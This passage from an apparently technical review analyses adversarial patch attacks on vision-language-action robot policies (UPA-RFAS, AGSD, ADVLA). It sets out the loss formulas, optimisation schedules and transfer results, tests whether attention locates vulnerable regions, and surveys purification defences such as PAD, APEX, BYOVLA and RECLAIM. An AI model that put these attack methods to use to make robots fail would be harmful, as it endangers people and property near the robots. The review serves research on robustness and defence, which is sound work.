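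*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) reports that dividing the scores by a constant before the softmax, which spreads attention more evenly, made a vision transformer more resistant to patches while rarely reducing its normal accuracy. In the example with 256 tokens, halving the scores would cut the raised token's share of attention from 37% to under 5%. The paper also reports that a patch misleads attention most easily when it lines up exactly with one of the model's squares. Alignment would matter less for a robot sticker large enough to cover several squares wherever it is placed.

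### UPA-RFAS: moving features that models share

UPA-RFAS stands for "Universal Patch Attack via Robust Feature, Attention, and Semantics". The attacker optimises one 50×50 patch on a surrogate model.

The main goal is to change the features that leave the surrogate's encoder and projector. One term, $L_1$, adds up the absolute changes in all the feature values. A contrastive term has the same form as EDPA's separation loss but compares whole frames instead of squares within a frame. Lu and colleagues process two frames at a time, so for the first of them the term reduces to

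$$\log\left(1+\exp\frac{\cos(z_1,\tilde z_2)-\cos(z_1,\tilde z_1)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $z_1$ holds the clean features of frame 1, $\tilde z_1$ and $\tilde z_2$ are the features of the two frames with the patch, and $\tau$ is 0.07. If the clean frame has a similarity of 0.9 to its own patched version and 0.5 to the other one, the term is about 0.003. If the patch lowers the 0.9 to 0.4, the term rises to 1.6. The attacker maximises both terms, so the features should move a long way and also lose their resemblance to the original frame.

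The optimisation alternates between two phases. In one, the attacker leaves the patch alone and uses eight PGD steps to find faint noise, at most 2/255 per colour value, that *reduces* the patch's effect on the features. In the other, the attacker keeps that noise and improves the patch for 50 steps, with a new random placement at each step. The finished attack uses only the patch. Lu and colleagues include the noise because attacks on image classifiers transfer better from surrogates that have been hardened against attack, and hardening a whole VLA model would be too expensive. (One sentence in the paper confines the noise to the patch's area, where the patch would cover it completely. The formula makes sense only if the noise covers the rest of the image, as the paper states elsewhere.)

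### The Patch Attention Dominance loss

During the patch phase, the attacker also maximises a loss that draws text-to-vision attention to the patch. The attacker runs the surrogate with and without the patch, averages the attention over all heads in the last two layers, and rescales each instruction token's weights so that its attention to the image sums to 1. Subtracting the rescaled weights without the patch from those with it gives the change in each visual token's share of attention.

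The loss includes only the 30% of instruction tokens that attend most strongly to the image in the clean run. Lu and colleagues treat these tokens as the most relevant to the action but don't test whether they are.

Let $d_{\text{patch}}$ be the total gain of the visual tokens under the patch, $d_{\text{non}}$ the total gain of all the others, and $n_{\text{top}}$ the largest gain of any single token outside the patch. Leaving out the averaging over instruction tokens, the loss is

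$$L_{\text{dominance}} = d_{\text{patch}} - 0.8\,\text{ReLU}(d_{\text{non}}) - \text{ReLU}\big(0.1-(d_{\text{patch}}-n_{\text{top}})\big)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Here is an example with only four visual tokens.

| | Patch | Bowl | Plate | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share without the patch | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Share with the patch | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
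| Change | +0.30 | −0.30 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

The first term, $d_{\text{patch}}$, is 0.30. The middle term penalises attention gained outside the patch, but $d_{\text{non}}$ is −0.30, so this penalty is zero. The last term applies a penalty unless the patch's gain exceeds the largest gain elsewhere by at least 0.1. The difference is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, so this penalty is also zero and the total loss is 0.30. If the patch had gained only 0.05 while the table gained 0.10, the last penalty would be 0.15 and the loss would fall to −0.10.

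The middle term has little effect. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the changes add up to 0 and $d_{\text{non}} = -d_{\text{patch}}$. The middle term is zero once the patch gains any attention on average, so it only makes the gradient steeper while the patch is losing attention.

There are two other reasons to expect a limited effect. First, the loss uses attention weights after the softmax, so it should also have the small-gradient problem that Lovisotto and colleagues found in Patch-Fool. Second, half of the attention it measures comes from the last layer, where capturing an instruction token's attention cannot affect the action unless that token is the final one before the action. This is because the action tokens use what the instruction tokens contained before that layer. Capturing attention one layer earlier can still have an effect. The loss would affect the robot's movement more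 directly if its text tokens included the action tokens, but Lu and colleagues describe them only as text.

### The semantic misalignment loss

UPA-RFAS has another loss that moves the patch's features towards common robot commands and away from the current instruction, because attracting attention to the patch doesn't determine what information the model takes from it.

The attacker averages the features of the visual tokens under the patch and scales the result to length 1, giving $v$. They compare $v$ with vectors $p_k$ for words such as "put", "open" and "left", and with a vector $t$ for the whole instruction, and maximise

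$$L_{\text{semantic}} = \log\sum_k \exp\left(\frac{v\cdot p_k}{0.3}\right) - 0.5\,v\cdot t$$

The sum is largest when the patch closely matches at least one command word, no matter which. Suppose there are two command words, and the patch's similarities to them are 0.6 and 0. Raising the 0.6 to 0.9 adds about 0.9 to the loss, while lowering the patch's similarity to the real instruction by 0.3 adds only 0.15. The loss therefore pushes the patch to resemble a command more than to differ from the real instruction.

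### Why should the patch work on another model?

Lu and colleagues base their argument for transfer on an assumption about features. If $f_s(x)$ holds the surrogate's features for an image and $f_v(x)$ the victim's, they assume that

$$f_v(x) = f_s(x)A + e(x)$$

where $A$ is a fixed matrix and $e(x)$ is the part that the matrix can't account for. They also assume that adding the patch changes $e(x)$ by no more than some amount $\varepsilon$. If the patch moves the surrogate's features by $\Delta z$ and the victim's by $\Delta g$, it follows that

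$$\|\Delta g\| \ge \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\| - \varepsilon$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ can scale a vector. If it is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 2, moving the surrogate's features by 10 moves the victim's by at least 3. If moving the surrogate's features in some direction has no effect on the victim's, $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is 0 and the bound doesn't guarantee that the victim's features move at all.

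As evidence, they fitted a linear map between the features of a surrogate and a target model and obtained an $R^2$ of about 0.654, meaning that the map accounted for roughly 65% of the variation in the target's features. They also found directions in which the two sets of features were almost perfectly correlated. These results are reasonable evidence that the models represent images in partly similar ways, which makes transfer plausible.

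$R^2$ doesn't establish the bound, though, because it describes the average fit, while $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ depends on the worst direction. Neither $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ nor $\varepsilon$ is among the measurements. The 35% of variation that the map misses could also grow when a patch pushes the features away from their usual values. Even a guaranteed change in the victim's features wouldn't guarantee a failed task, because the robot might still move correctly.

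### Transfer to OpenVLA-OFT and π0

Lu and colleagues tested the attack on one OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four LIBERO suites, on four OpenVLA-OFT models trained on one suite each, and on π0. They ran 100 episodes per suite and placed the patches where they wouldn't cover the objects. They made the patches on two surrogate models, the OpenVLA version for LIBERO's Long suite and the general OpenVLA model with BridgeData V2. The table gives task success rates in per cent, averaged over the suites, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The rival in each column is the older attack (UMA, UADA or TMA) that lowered the success rate most.

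| Victim | No patch | Rival, LIBERO surrogate | UPA-RFAS, LIBERO surrogate | Rival, BridgeData surrogate | UPA-RFAS, BridgeData surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one joint model | 98.25 | 41.25 | 5.75 | 65.0 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, four separate models | 97.0 | 60.75 | 43.5 | 84.5 | 61.5 |
| π0 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 86.0 | 89.0 | 83.5 |

In the strongest case, UPA-RFAS cuts OpenVLA-OFT's success from 98.25% to 5.75%. The attacker never used this model's parameters, but OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of the surrogate and may have kept many of its features. Against π0, which has a different base model and training data, UPA-RFAS lowers success by only 6 to 8.5 points. With the LIBERO surrogate, it beats the strongest rival on π0 by 2.5 points, about one standard error. UPA-RFAS clearly transfers within the OpenVLA family, but these results don't show that it is a strong attack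 on VLA models in general.

The paper's tables label the BridgeData columns "physical", as Taowen Wang and colleagues did, but the scores again come from the LIBERO simulator. It seems likely that these attacks are weaker because the attacker optimised the patch on scenes that look quite different from LIBERO's, so it transfers less well. Lu and colleagues suggest that the attacks are weaker partly because a real robot's smoothed movements and mechanical redundancy can compensate for errors, but that can't explain a result from a simulator.

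The paper also reports a separate test on a real robot, with three tasks repeated three times. The robot failed every attempt with the patch in view, and the patch worked from different positions. If that means nine failures in nine attempts, the true failure rate could be as low as about 72% (at 95% confidence). The paper presents the test as qualitative and gives no success rate without the patch, so the test shows that the attack can work physically but not how reliably.

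### How much does the attention loss contribute?

Lu and colleagues removed one component of the attack at a time and ran 400 episodes with each version. They used the BridgeData surrogate and the four separate OpenVLA-OFT models.

| Version of the attack | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full UPA-RFAS | 61.5 |
| Without the two-phase optimisation | 62.25 |
| Without the Patch Attention Dominance loss | 62.5 |
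| Without the semantic misalignment loss | 63.5 |
| Without $L_1$ | 64.0 |
| Without the contrastive term | 70.75 |
| Without either feature term | 85.75 |

Removing the Patch Attention Dominance loss raises task success by one percentage point. The standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points, so the result is compatible with the loss having no effect or with it lowering task success by up to about 8 points. The effect also varies by suite. Without the loss, the attack is weaker on Long, where task success rises from 27% to 38%, but stronger on Object, where it falls from 74% to 67%.

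Removing the feature terms from the loss raises task success by 24 points, far more than chance could explain, so most of the attack's effect on these models comes from changing features. A patch trained with only the attention and semantic losses still lowers success 11 points below the clean rate. However, the comparison doesn't include a random patch, so some of that drop may come from having any unusual patch in view.

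Lu and colleagues conclude that every component consistently helps. The averages all support this, but four of the differences are 2.5 points or less. Another of their experiments suggests that results can vary for reasons other than the loss. When they kept the semantic loss but used only direction words, success rose to 75.0%, well above the 63.5% without the loss. Perhaps a poor choice of words harms the attack, or perhaps separately optimised patches differ a lot in strength. Repeating the optimisation several times for each version would distinguish between these explanations. Repeating the ablation in the strongest transfer case would also help, because the attention loss might matter more there.

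Patch size has a much clearer effect than the attention loss. A patch covering 3% of the image leaves success at 79.75%, and one covering 10% reduces it to 20.75%.

### Independent tests

Later papers compared UPA-RFAS with random patches on models outside the OpenVLA family. *RefCloth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results on π0 and its successor π0.5, and *TAPDreamer* (2026) reports results on the world action model FastWAM. The table gives success rates in per cent.

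| Victim | No patch | Random patch | UPA-RFAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (Liu, Li and colleagues) | 89.75 | 72.5 | 63.25 |
| π0.5 (Liu, Li and colleagues) | 94.0 | 86.5 | 83.5 |
| FastWAM (*TAPDreamer*) | 97.65 | 81.45 | 76.55 |

In all three cases, a random patch alone produces most of the drop. On π0, UPA-RFAS lowers success by 26.5 points and random patterns lower it by 17.25. The comparison may be slightly unfair to UPA-RFAS, because Liu, Li and colleagues list several patches for the random control and only one for UPA-RFAS. Still, transfer to unrelated models looks weak in all three tests.

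Liu, Li and colleagues also tested the attack's losses separately from the patch's shape. They adapted the UPA-RFAS and EDPA objectives to optimise the pattern of a simulated 60×40 cm tablecloth, using OpenVLA-OFT as the surrogate. On π0, the success rate was 75.75% with a plain cloth, 25.25% with the UPA-RFAS pattern and 14.25% with the EDPA pattern. On π0.5, the rates were 92.75%, 64.25% and 57.0%. EDPA, whose loss does not use attention, reduced success more on both models.

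RefCloth, their own attack, lowered success further, to 13.25% on π0 and 49.0% on π0.5. It maximises the change in the surrogate's action-token features and doesn't use attention either. Even so, the surrogate's action tokens attended to the cloth more than to random patterns in all eight main-camera views they examined, and in seven of the eight wrist views. A pattern can evidently attract attention as a side effect of corrupting features.

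Pang and colleagues provide further evidence that the feature terms can work alone. They optimised a patch using only the feature terms from UPA-RFAS, on the vision-language model that the victim's developers had started from. The patch lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 68.75% to 41.5%, and that of UniVLA, another VLA model, from 93.1% to 55.9%.

What the features come to represent may also help explain the transfer. Lu and colleagues say that their patch, unlike UADA's, doesn't imitate objects, and judging by its appearance, that seems fair. But its effect inside the model resembles the "phantom robot" that Wang, Xu and Li found with UADA. Models trained on similar robot footage could share this response regardless of how the patch affects attention.

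### Targeting the action tokens instead

Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption (AGSD), a later attack in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), maximises the average attention weight from the tokens that produce the action to the visual tokens under the patch, over the last three layers. It also uses losses that disrupt image features and the match between image and text, but the attention loss has the largest weight. Targeting action tokens avoids the problem with instruction tokens in the last layer, though the loss still uses attention weights after the softmax.

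OpenVLA failed every LIBERO episode under the full attack, compared with an average of 49.5% of episodes with a random patch and 23.2% with no patch. Random patches probably caused so many failures because they could land anywhere in the image and might cover an object.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested the attention loss by itself, which Lu and colleagues didn't do. The attention loss raised OpenVLA's failure rate, as did the other two losses without it, and combining all three raised it most in every suite. This is better evidence for targeting attention than the UPA-RFAS ablation. But the attack was white-box, so the result doesn't show that capturing attention helps a patch transfer.

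They claim strong transfer, with average failure rates of 97.7% on OpenVLA-OFT and 62.6% on π0. But they also show patches optimised for OpenVLA-OFT and say they used these patches in the evaluations, so the result on that model may not be a transfer result. Their comparison with EDPA is also uncertain. The EDPA failure rates on both models match those that Xu and colleagues published, to the decimal, and may have been measured in that earlier paper's different set-up.

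The physical trials of AGSD are more informative than those of UPA-RFAS. On a PiPER robot arm, a printed AGSD patch reduced average success over three tasks from 72% to 23%, with 100 trials for each task and condition. Success at stacking objects had the largest relative drop, from 66% to 14%. The printed patch combined all three losses, so it's unclear from these trials how much of the drop came from capturing attention.

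## Does attention show where the policy is vulnerable?

Lu and colleagues write that the attention of a few instruction words to the image "decides which visual regions control the policy". If they are right, an attention map comes close to showing where the policy is vulnerable, and ADVLA and the attention-placed patch rely on much the same assumption. But a model can attend to a region that has little effect on the action, and a region that has a large effect may not be where a small change does the most damage.

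A token can get more attention than another and still have less effect, because its contribution to a layer is its attention weight times its value vector. Suppose a square of bare table gets a weight of 0.6 and has a value vector of length 0.1, while a square showing the mug gets a weight of 0.05 and has a value vector of length 4. The table contributes 0.06 and the mug 0.2, so the mug contributes over three times as much with a twelfth of the attention. Later layers can then amplify or cancel either contribution.

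A region's effect on the action, measured by painting over it, can also differ from its vulnerability to attack. Suppose the action is a single number that depends linearly on two colour values in each of two squares, A and B. Raising one of A's values by 1 raises the action by 3, and raising the other by 1 lowers it by 3. Raising either of B's values by 1 raises the action by 1. If all four values are 10 above the image's average, painting over A with the average colour leaves the action unchanged because the two effects cancel, while painting over B changes it by 20. But an attacker who can move each value by at most 1 in either direction can change the action by 6 through A and only 2 through B, so A is the better target even though painting over it has no effect.

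### The argument over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) examined a related question, whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks that process text. Jain and Wallace found that a word's attention weight often correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of its importance, and with the change in the output when they removed the word. For many examples, they could also find a very different set of attention weights that gave almost the same prediction. They argued that this makes it hard to call either set the reason for the prediction.

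In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had swapped the attention weights one example at a time and kept the rest of the network fixed, although a network learns its attention together with everything else. So they trained whole models to attend differently while keeping the original predictions. The resulting weights helped a simpler model less than the original ones did, which suggests that the original attention had captured something real. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be good without being the only one.

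An attacker needs only a ranking of squares by how much damage changing each one would do, not an explanation. For that purpose, the weak correlations are the more worrying result. But both papers tested text classifiers, so tests on robot policies are needed to measure how well attention ranks squares there.

### Tokens that collect attention for no visible reason

Softmax makes each token's attention weights add up to 1, even when no image square is useful to that token. Trained networks often put much of this weight on a few tokens with little relevant content. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks.

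*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) reports a version of this in large image encoders, including DINOv2, one of OpenVLA's two encoders. A few tokens in plain background areas had unusually long vectors and attracted a lot of attention. These tokens had lost much of the detail of their own squares of the image and carried information about the whole image instead. Adding a few spare tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image made the attention maps much cleaner. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that VLA models typically discard the registers after use.

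An attacker who ranks squares by encoder attention could therefore use part of the budget on bare table. In Zhang and colleagues' example images for ADVLA, attention falls mainly on the robot arm, so background sinks don't seem to dominate there. They might in other frames, depending on which encoder supplies the attention map and whether it has registers.

Text-to-vision attention has sinks too. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) compares ten vision-language models. In seven, image sinks receive between a quarter and four fifths of the attention to the image, measured at the layer where this share peaks. In the other three, they receive at most 12%. Most of this difference seems to come from the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but have different language models, and sinks receive 2% of the image attention in one and 24% in the other.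 An attention map that works well for one VLA model may therefore work poorly for another with a different language model.

The choice of layer also matters. *SAGE* (2026) shows attention maps from a vision-language model for three prompts. In the early and final layers, attention falls on nearly the same image regions whatever the prompt, and only the middle layers respond much to the wording. The Patch Attention Dominance loss uses the last two layers on the assumption that attention there reflects the instruction, and these maps cast doubt on that assumption. OpenVLA may behave differently, which is easy to test by changing the instruction while keeping the frame fixed and checking whether the attention map changes.

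An attention sink can still affect a policy's output. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) reports that when a policy predicts a sequence of actions, the first and last action tokens receive especially high attention, and calls them "radial action sinks". *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) then intervened on these tokens in π0.5 and found that the high attention came from their position in the sequence, as the sink account would suggest, but that their values still carried information that affected the output. These are action tokens, not parts of an image, but for image tokens too, we probably need to measure separately how much attention they receive and what information they carry.

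### What happens when low-attention tokens disappear

The best measurements come from work on making robots faster. A VLA model runs faster if it drops most of its visual tokens partway through the computation, a technique called token pruning. Many pruning methods use attention to choose which tokens to keep. *SpecPrune-VLA* (2025) treats a visual token as important if attention between it and the instruction is high. *Bridging the Semantic-Action Gap in Visual Token Pruning for Efficient VLA Inference* (2025) introduces VLA-Pruner, which also uses attention from recent action tokens, on the grounds that the visual tokens relevant to the instruction aren't always the ones relevant to the movement.

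Lee, Lee and colleagues (*POKE*, 2026) tested how well such rankings predict the action. They took 625 frames from unpruned runs of OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO's Long suite, kept 32 of the 512 visual tokens in each, and measured how much the predicted actions changed. They also ran whole tasks on all four suites with the same number of tokens. In the table, FastV ranks tokens by attention in an early layer, while POKE, their own method, ranks them by an estimate of each token's effect on the action.

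| How the 32 tokens are chosen | Change in the action, relative to random choice | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 19.6 |
| FastV (early attention) | 0.37 | 77.1 |
| VLA-Pruner (text and action attention) | 0.33 | 89.3 |
| POKE (highest estimated effect) | 0.25 | 93.8 |
| No pruning | 0 | 96.7 |

Attention identifies what affects the action far better than chance, but clearly less well than measuring the effect does. POKE's masks changed the action less than those of both attention-based methods on all ten tasks. In one illustrated frame, the attention-based mask keeps the bowl and the gripper but omits the plate where the robot has to put the bowl.

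These methods differ in more than their rankings, so Lee and colleagues also trained the same small selection network twice, once to predict attention and once to predict the effect on the action. Success was modestly lower with attention, by 1.6 to 6.0 points, in all eight combinations of policy, suite and selection rule. *SAFE-Pruner* (2026) reports that pruning OpenVLA-OFT by early-layer attention loses tokens that matter later, and that this loss rises sharply when few tokens remain. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Token Compression in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses both signals, ranking tokens by an action-based score while trying to keep those with the most attention.

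The original OpenVLA completed 71.75% of tasks when its language model kept only 32 of the 256 visual tokens, compared with 73.5% when it kept them all. The 32 tokens were chosen by the version of POKE that also favours variety among tokens. Yet ADVLA makes the same model fail almost every task by slightly changing 25 squares. A policy can evidently work without most of its visual information and still fail when a little of it is false, so an experiment that removes tokens can't show where an attack would work best.

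### Gradient and occlusion maps

Perturbing parts of the image shows what a policy depends on more directly than attention does. To make an occlusion map, a researcher covers one square, runs the model again and records how far the action moves, then repeats this for every square. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, BYOVLA, which perturbs larger regions and measures how much each one influences the predicted action. These methods give causal evidence about the action, but only for the particular covering or perturbation used. In the two-square example, an occlusion map would point the attacker to B.

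Lee and colleagues approximate this kind of test with derivatives. They define the action sensitivity of visual token $i$ as

$$s_i = \big\|J_i\,(x_i - b)\big\|$$

where $x_i$ is the token's vector, $b$ is the average vector for the same camera and $J_i$ holds the derivatives of the action with respect to the token. The score estimates how much the action would change if the token became average. Computing it exactly for OpenVLA-OFT takes 56 backward passes, one for each of seven numbers in eight time steps. One pass through a random combination of those numbers gives a usable estimate, whose ranking of tokens within a camera view has a correlation of about 0.80 with the exact one.

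An attacker with a pixel budget needs something slightly different, and Lee and colleagues make the distinction themselves: their score measures the effect of removing a token's information, not sensitivity to arbitrary changes. If $g$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the colour values in a square and each may change by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest possible rise in the loss is, to a first approximation,

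$$\max_{|\delta_k|\le\varepsilon}\ g\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\sum_k |g_k|$$

The natural way to choose 25 squares is therefore to add up the absolute gradients in each square and take the 25 highest totals. In the example, the totals are 6 for A and 2 for B, which correctly ranks A as the better square to attack.

| Map | What it measures | Passes through the model per frame, for 256 squares |
|---|---|---|
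| Attention | a square's share of a mixture inside one layer | 1 forward |
| Occlusion | the change in the action when a square is covered | 257 forward |
| Action sensitivity | the estimated change when a token becomes average | 1 forward, 1 or more backward |
| Summed absolute gradient | the estimated rise in the loss from the best small change | 1 forward, 1 backward |

ADVLA's attacker already computes a gradient for the whole image before applying the mask, so ranking squares by that gradient would need no extra pass. The ranking would be imperfect because the gradient changes as the image does and reflects damage to the visual features, not to the action. Still, it is the obvious baseline for testing whether attention finds the vulnerable squares.

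### The control that is missing

A fair test would compare attacks on the 25 squares with the most attention, the 25 with the least, and several random sets of 25, using the same budget and number of iterations for each. Of these, Zhang and colleagues report only the high-attention attack. Their random-noise runs covered the whole image, so they can't replace the low-attention or random-set runs.

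None of the other attacks on VLA models discussed so far provides the missing comparison. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues come closest with their random-placement test, but it used a contiguous patch and had no low-attention position. On image classifiers, Fu and colleagues found that choosing a square by attention instead of at random made only a small difference to Patch-Fool. Someone may have run this comparison with sparse perturbations on a robot policy elsewhere, but for now ADVLA's claim lacks that test.

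The result of this test is hard to predict. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the 16 most sensitive tokens in each camera view held about 84% of the total squared sensitivity. If vulnerability to small changes is equally concentrated, 25 random squares would mostly miss the vulnerable tokens, and attention would help to the extent that it points to them. But the vision encoders mix information between squares, so changing 25 squares almost anywhere may be enough.

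The perturbation budget would have to be small enough for a difference between the rules to show. At 4/255, ADVLA already causes near-total failure, and perturbing low-attention squares might do the same. At the weaker setting of 2/255 and two iterations, ADVLA-TKM causes about 39% failure, so another rule's failure rate could be noticeably higher or lower. With 2,000 episodes for each rule, the standard error of a difference there is about 1.5 points, so a gap of four points or more would be fairly convincing.

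High-attention squares probably sit close together on the arm, while random ones are scattered, so masking a 5×5 block in a random position would separate the effect of compactness from that of attention. A second test could use a mask drawn from the robot's known position. If that did as much damage as the attention mask, the attention map would add nothing beyond the arm's location.

### Does the pattern do the damage, or the obstruction?

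Some of the damage a patch does may come simply from hiding part of the scene or looking strange. Five results on OpenVLA show the effect of unoptimised patches. Taowen Wang and colleagues developed UADA, and Zhang, Yin and colleagues developed AGSD. The table's last two columns give average failure rates, in per cent, over the four LIBERO suites.

| Test | Unoptimised patch | Position | No patch | With patch |
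|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taowen Wang and colleagues | random noise | clear of robot and objects | 23.5 | 28.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues | shuffled UADA patch | background | 31.3 | 30.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues | plain grey | background | 31.3 | 32.1 |
| Xu and colleagues | random noise | not stated | 25.3 | 46.7 |
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | random patch | anywhere in the image | 23.2 | 49.5 |

Zhu and colleagues made an especially good control by randomly rearranging the pixels of a finished UADA patch, which keeps every colour but destroys the pattern. They put both versions in the same places on the background, with the robot and objects starting from the same positions. OpenVLA completed 69.6% of tasks with the shuffled patch in view and none with the original. At those patch locations, practically all of the damage comes from the arrangement of the pixels.

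By contrast, the noise patches that Xu and colleagues used as a control for EDPA raised OpenVLA's failure rate by about 21 percentage points, well over a quarter of the rise that EDPA caused. The increases were about 12 points for OpenVLA-OFT and 5 for π0, a smaller share of EDPA's effect on those models.

The patch's position is the most natural explanation for the disagreement. The changes were small in the three tests that kept the patch off the robot and the objects, and largest in the one that allowed it anywhere. Xu and colleagues don't say where the patches were during their runs, but they acknowledge that a patch may sometimes cover an important object. Chance is a less likely explanation. Zhu and colleagues' clean rate comes from only 80 episodes, so their experiment could easily miss an effect of five or ten points, but it should have detected one of 21 points.

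But covering objects can't fully explain the effect. Xu and colleagues also retrained the vision encoder to resist EDPA patches and repeated the noise test. With the new encoder, the failure rate was 26.8% without a patch and 27.2% with a noise patch, so the patch made almost no difference even though it still covered part of the scene. If the noise patch had caused failures mainly by hiding the bowl, it should still have raised the failure rate, unless the new encoder had learned to fill in the missing part, which is conceivable in scenes as repetitive as LIBERO's.

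A more likely explanation is that the patch's position and pattern both matter. Because the encoder mixes information between squares, a noisy patch beside the gripper could corrupt the representation of squares it doesn't cover, while the same noise in an empty corner would have less to corrupt. Comparing shuffled, grey and noise patches at matched distances from the arm would test this. It would also show whether a grey patch does less harm than a noise patch that hides the same area.

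A stable attention map is weak evidence that a patch has left the policy unharmed. In the attention plots by Xu and colleagues, a noise patch left OpenVLA's text-to-vision attention largely as it was on clean frames, unlike the EDPA patch in the same corner. Yet noise patches nearly doubled the failure rate in the same paper. The patches in the failure tests may not have been in that corner, so the two results don't contradict each other.

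## Can a defence find and repair the attacked region while the robot runs?

Purification is one way to protect a VLA model without retraining it. The defence finds a suspicious region of the camera image, edits it, and passes the edited image to the model. The edit has to remove enough of the patch to stop it misleading the model, without removing anything the robot needs to see. The defence also has to keep working from frame to frame while the arm and the objects move.

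### Looking for pixels that don't belong

*PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Patch-Agnostic Defense for object detectors, which are networks that draw labelled boxes around people and things. The defence relies on two expected differences between a patch and its surroundings. The surroundings should not help to predict what is in the patch, and the patch should respond differently to image compression because it came from another source.

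The PAD defence measures predictability by sliding a window over the image and computing the mutual information between each window and its neighbours, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It checks compression by resaving the image at several JPEG quality settings and measuring how much each pixel changes. It averages the two resulting heat maps, keeps the highest fifth of the values and removes small specks. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a pretrained network that outlines every region in an image, then supplies sharper boundaries. PAD blacks out each outlined region if the remaining heat map covers more than half of it.

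The explanation of the mutual-information step doesn't match its formulas. According to the explanation, a patch should share little information with its surroundings, but the formulas keep the regions where mutual information is high. Unless the code inverts the map, the defence probably finds patches because of how it estimates mutual information. For example, two invented windows of four pixels each could have the unrelated values 12, 200, 75, 140 and 33, 90, 251, 7. Because no value repeats, each value in one window pairs with exactly one in the other, and the formula gives 2 bits, the maximum for four pixels. Two windows of plain wall, with every value at 100, give 0. In small windows, the estimate therefore mostly detects busy texture, which brick walls and cluttered shelves have as well as noisy patches.

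In the original tests, a 100×100 noise patch cut one detector's score from 96.1 to 3.8 out of 100, and the PAD defence restored it to 96.3. Natural-looking patches were harder to locate, and PAD found 31% to 81% of them, depending on the patch. On clean images, PAD changed three detectors' scores by less than half a point.

A later test on driving images went much worse. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that the PAD defence lowered the attack's success rate only from 60.0% to 57.3% on one dataset and raised it from 38.4% to 50.7% on another. The defence often missed most or all of the patch, and it sometimes blacked out buildings behind pedestrians. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Positives Matter*, attribute such false alarms to a lack of semantic understanding. They propose a method for reasoning about what a suspected region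 shows, and report that it doubles overall localisation accuracy.

APEX, which Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, first uses an object detector to narrow the search to regions where the detector has at least 10% confidence that a protected object, usually a person, is present. The threshold is low because a patch that hides a person typically pushes the confidence below 50%, but rarely below 10%. Inside each region, APEX combines a mutual-information map with a map of abrupt edges and outlines the patch with SAM. LaMa, a network that fills in missing parts of images, then replaces the patch. The first step suits surveillance footage better than images of a robot's table, where a patch may not be near any object the detector recognises.

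APEX takes 6.9 to 9.2 seconds per image on one Nvidia A6000 GPU. In one test, eight GPUs reduced the average to 1.2 seconds, but only by processing different images at the same time. A robot can't benefit from this because it has to move before it can capture its next image.

### Testing what the policy reacts to

*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduces BYOVLA, which looks for image regions that are irrelevant to the task but affect the robot's movement. At the start of an episode, GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, lists the irrelevant objects and backgrounds, and a second model, Grounded-SAM2, finds them in the image. BYOVLA blurs each object in turn and compares the predicted movement with and without the blur. If the difference is at least 2 mm, a third model, Inpaint Anything, removes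 the object from the image. BYOVLA tests backgrounds by adding noise instead of blur, and recolours those that change the predicted movement by at least 1 mm.

In trials on a real arm, clutter sharply reduced the success rate of Octo, a small VLA model, from its usual 67%. BYOVLA restored it, but removing every irrelevant object did not. Hancock and colleagues think heavy editing made the image too unlike Octo's training data, which included clutter. Using GradCAM, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, to choose which regions to edit didn't restore performance either. In the frame they show, GradCAM missed most of the irrelevant objects that Octo was sensitive to. On OpenVLA, BYOVLA and removing every irrelevant object helped about equally.

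These trials used ordinary kitchen objects, not adversarial patches. BYOVLA could remove a patch only if GPT-4o listed it as irrelevant, which seems likely for a sticker on an empty table and less likely for a pattern on the object the robot has to lift. GPT-4o overlooked some ordinary clutter, such as silver lids on the stove. Finding, testing and editing the regions took about two seconds, not counting the time GPT-4o took. Hancock and colleagues usually chose the regions to edit only once per episode, because choosing again at every step brought no further benefit. They think this is because the scenes were static and the tasks fairly simple.

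### How RECLAIM finds a suspicious region

RECLAIM, the defence by Zhu and colleagues, needs no additional model. It finds suspicious regions using the VLA model's own attention and chooses what to do with them based on how the model responds to trial edits. The defender must be able to read the model's attention and action probabilities, and must know the robot's joint angles and shape, and the camera's position. RECLAIM also needs some normal images beforehand to set its thresholds, but it doesn't need examples of patches or a clean copy of the frame.

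RECLAIM starts its search with the attention that a summary token in the encoder gives to each square of the image. For each square, it keeps a running average of this attention and divides it by how much the attention has fluctuated. A patch that stays in place and keeps attracting attention therefore scores highly. However, the arm, the gripper and useful objects also attract attention.

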